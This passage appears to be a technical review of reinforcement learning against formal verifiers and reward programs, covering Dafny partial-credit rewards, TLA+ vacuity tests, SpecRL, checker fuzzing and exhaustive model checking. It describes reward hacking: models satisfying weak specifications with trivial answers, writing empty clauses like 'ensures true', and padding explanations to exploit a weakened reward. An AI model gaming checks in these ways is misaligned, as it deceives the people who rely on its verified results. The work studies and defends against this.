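Later work has mostly concerned programs, such as those written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny's `requires` clauses restrict a program's inputs, and its `ensures` clauses state what must be true of the outputs. The verifier turns these clauses into logical statements called proof obligations and tries to prove each one. A successful proof covers every input, not just the ones tested. The verifier often needs further annotations, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop.

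A reward that depends only on whether the whole proof succeeds can leave the model with nothing to learn from. Many projects train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same task and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If every answer in the group fails, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no signal. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training with Dafny, gives the probability that a group of K independent answers contains both successes and failures as

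1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ,

where p is the probability that one answer succeeds. With K = 8, this is 0.99 for p = 0.5 but only 0.08 for p = 0.01.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, therefore reward partial proofs. Their model receives a fixed specification and writes both the code and its annotations. For each kind of obligation c, they count in advance how many the task requires, N_c. If the verifier reports e_c failures, the score is

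Ω = Σ w_c · max(0, N_c − e_c)/N_c ÷ Σ w_c.

The weight w_c is 1 for `ensures` clauses and 0.5 for safety checks such as array bounds. A program that fails one of four `ensures` obligations and passes both safety checks scores (0.75 + 0.5)/1.5, or 0.83. Because the counts are fixed, the model can't raise its score by adding easy obligations.

A separate audit looks for answers that change the specification or tell the verifier to assume what they should prove. Bonuses and penalties then put the possible outcomes in order:

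| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes its conclusion | −2 or less |

On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, a model with 35 billion parameters produced verified code in 66.1 per cent of cases before training and 93.5 per cent after training with partial credit. With a yes-or-no reward and otherwise identical training, it reached only 71.0 per cent. Partial credit mattered much less when the model only had to add annotations to correct code, where it reached 76.7 per cent with partial credit and 75.2 per cent with the yes-or-no reward. Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on the held-out tasks, so all of these results are somewhat optimistic.

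### When the written specification is too weak

The audit protects the specification as written, but training can still exploit a specification that was too weak from the start. In one case from the thesis, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve programming problems translated into Dafny, and its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. An inspection of five logged problems showed how it had earned some of this reward. The specification for a problem about packing cowbells required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Both programs meet their specifications, so the verifier was right to accept them.

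The thesis then used another language model to rate every specification in a larger collection and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. On the held-out part of this set, the reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097, compared with 0.539 at the end of the original run. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the difference doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from weak specifications.

Mathematical proofs have the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward programs, describes an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some of the formal statements were vacuous and others were impossible to prove.

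A proof can also be about the wrong program. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues asked their model to fix bugs in real Python projects. For each bug, the model wrote a patch and a separate verified program that captured the required behaviour. At the start of this training, the verified program was correct in 76.1 per cent of episodes, but the patch passed the project's hidden tests in only 59.6 per cent, so in at least 16.5 per cent of episodes the proof succeeded but the patch failed. This is a form of model gap, since the verifier never examined the patch.

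### When the language model writes the specification

The incentive to exploit weak specifications is strongest when the model writes the specification itself. *TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn descriptions of systems into TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. Each answer includes an invariant, a property that should hold in every reachable state, and the model checker TLC searches those states for a violation. The invariant `TRUE` would pass on every task. As *TLA+-Bench* (2026) also points out, a model checker can pass a specification that asserts nothing, a problem called vacuous satisfaction.

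Spencer and colleagues therefore make a small change to the invariant and run TLC again. For a counter that takes the values 0, 1 and 2, they might change `n ∈ 0..2` to `n ∈ 1..2`. TLC then finds a violation at n = 0, which shows that the original bound was not vacuous. An answer earns full credit only if the changed invariant fails.

This test excludes `TRUE` but not every empty invariant. The formula `n = n` is also always true, but one of the permitted changes replaces = with ≠, which makes it false in every state. TLC then finds a violation, and the invariant earns full credit. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that subtler empty invariants can pass.

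The model solved 9 of 30 held-out problems, compared with 4 after supervised training alone and none before any training. Because there were so few problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final success rate is wide, from about 15 to 49 per cent. Most of the successful answers followed the same simple template, and TLC typically checked systems with only three processes.

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the model a finished Dafny program and ask it to write the specification. A model rewarded only for passing the verifier could write `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. The verifier checks that the specification permits everything the program does, but not whether the specification also permits things the program never does.

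To test for this, SpecRL runs the program on sample inputs and replaces the outputs with wrong ones. One example is a program that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty:

| Input | Correct output | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14, 100, 3 |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 |

A complete specification rejects all four wrong outputs. If the specification requires only that the result for a non-empty array be at least as large as every element, it rejects the 3 and accepts the rest. If it also requires the result to be an element of the array, it rejects 14 and 100 too.

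The reward has four parts, and an answer that fails one stage earns nothing for the later ones:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer contains a readable Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier accepts it | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong outputs | 0.50 × share rejected |

The two specifications above earn 0.625 and 0.875. Under this scheme alone, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but doesn't verify would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward for empty clauses such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. They also give none if the model changes the program or adds an `assume` statement, which the verifier accepts without proof. These rules might miss an empty clause written in a less obvious form, but such a clause would reject no wrong outputs and so earn at most 0.50.

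Huang and colleagues tested the method on 232 programs not used in training, with eight attempts per program. They compared it with a reward based on *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project that trained models with Dafny's verifier. The comparison reward gives full credit when Dafny can prove that the new specification is at least as strong as a reference specification, instead of counting rejected outputs.

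| Model | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, supervised training only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Same model, reference-based reward | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| Same model, SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.1, no special training | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The model trained with SpecRL verified 39 programs, compared with 26 after supervised training, but it still failed on most of them. One case shows why the reference-based reward stops helping. For a program that searches a list for a name, the reference specification rejected only 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The model trained with the reference-based reward wrote a specification that rejected 5. Because this exceeded the reference, it earned full credit, and a stronger specification would not have earned more. The SpecRL model's specification rejected all 8.

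The verifier remains a necessary part of the reward. When Huang and colleagues trained a smaller model without it, the share of wrong outputs rejected in single attempts rose from 22.2 to 29.4 per cent, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. The clause `ensures false` shows how this can happen, since it rejects every output, right or wrong.

SpecRL computes both parts of the reward on the assumption that the program is correct. If the program mistakenly returned the second-largest element, SpecRL could treat the largest as a wrong output, and a specification that described the bug accurately would earn full reward.

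### Errors that training can exploit

A reward program that makes random mistakes does less harm than one with a loophole. Suppose a program accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻. The difference between the average reward for a right answer and for a wrong one is then

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

As long as J is positive, right answers receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, and random errors mainly slow learning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, which made J 0.2. The model still scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards.

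In another experiment, the reward program accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent when the program was correct. When a loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A gap in a formal specification resembles the "python" loophole, because an exact checker rewards the same wrong answer every time.

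### Testing the checker before training

Developers can look for such loopholes before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this by fuzzing, which means running a program on many awkward inputs to provoke mistakes. Ray generates answers known to be right or wrong, such as a solution that mentions the correct number but gives a different final answer. He then scores these answers with two versions of each reward program, one with deliberate faults and one with stricter rules.

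| Type of answer | Wrong answers accepted, faulty version | Wrong answers accepted, strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 86.9% | 0% |
| Code | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray planted the faults, so these rates don't show how common such faults are in practice. The speed at which a search can find them is more informative. A search that saw only the rewards found a loophole in the faulty mathematics program within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all 100. The search picked from a fixed set of answer templates, so a language model might take longer.

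In the same test, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of wrong mathematics answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest. Ray also tested existing software. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. Another library, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it can recognise a wrong call that it can parse.

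*RoMA* tests the success checks in 5,000 simulated robot environments written by a language model. Each environment contains a function, `check()`, which decides whether the robot has completed its task. The same function selects the demonstrations for supervised training and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, so a mistake affects both. Before accepting an environment, the system tests three conditions:

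1. `check()` returns false in the starting state.
2. It returns true in a constructed goal state.
3. It returns false in constructed failures, such as a swap in which only one of two objects has moved.

Of the reports produced while the language model wrote environments, 12.9 per cent flagged a faulty check, and these reports prompted the revisions, mentioned earlier, to a fifth of the environments. After the revisions, 99.9 per cent met all three conditions, but only 86.1 per cent contained any constructed failures. In the others, the third condition held because there were no failures to reject. The same language model writes each check and the failures used to test it, so it may overlook the same case in both.

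A check can meet all three conditions and still be wrong. In the doorway example, suppose `check()` repeats the labelling mistake of treating every finished episode as a success. It then rewards a collision, but it still meets all three conditions if the only constructed failure is a robot that is waiting after 30 steps.

### Exhaustive checks in finite environments

A test covers only the states that someone chose, but in a finite environment a model checker can cover all of them. For the doorway, three queries compare `check()` with the label "passed":

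| Query | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| `E<> check && !passed` | Whether the check ever accepts a failure |
| `A[] (passed imply check)` | Whether it accepts every success |
| `Pmax=? [F ("check" & !"passed")]` | How reliably a policy could exploit a false success |

The last query is especially useful because it shows whether training could exploit the error. For the faulty check, the answer is 1 because a robot can always push. An answer of 0 would prove that no policy can reach a false success in the model.

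These queries need a definition of success that is independent of `check()`. A developer who has one could often use it directly as the reward. Comparing the two is more useful when the reward program has less information than the simulator, for example when it must determine success from camera images.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, study rules that allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the target domain. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can compute every decision and find the smallest sets of features that determine it. A language model then explains each decision by citing features, and the exact reward measures how well the cited features match those that determine the decision.

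Arunkumar and colleagues also trained the model with deliberately weakened rewards. One tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing all ten features always passes this test, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one explanation, it cited eight features when three determined the decision, giving a precision of 3/8, a recall of 1 and an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.55. On held-out cases, the model's score under the weakened reward reached 0.940, while its score under the exact reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward instead raised that score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

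Exhaustive comparison can also measure the effect of an outdated checker before training. Leaving out one rule changed 10.1 per cent of decisions, or about 12,600 combinations, while leaving out another changed only 2.3 per cent. An explanation can be worded in any number of ways, but ten features allow only 1,024 different sets of citations. A program could therefore compare the weakened and exact scores for every set in every combination, about 127 million cases, and list all the citation patterns that the weakened reward overvalues.
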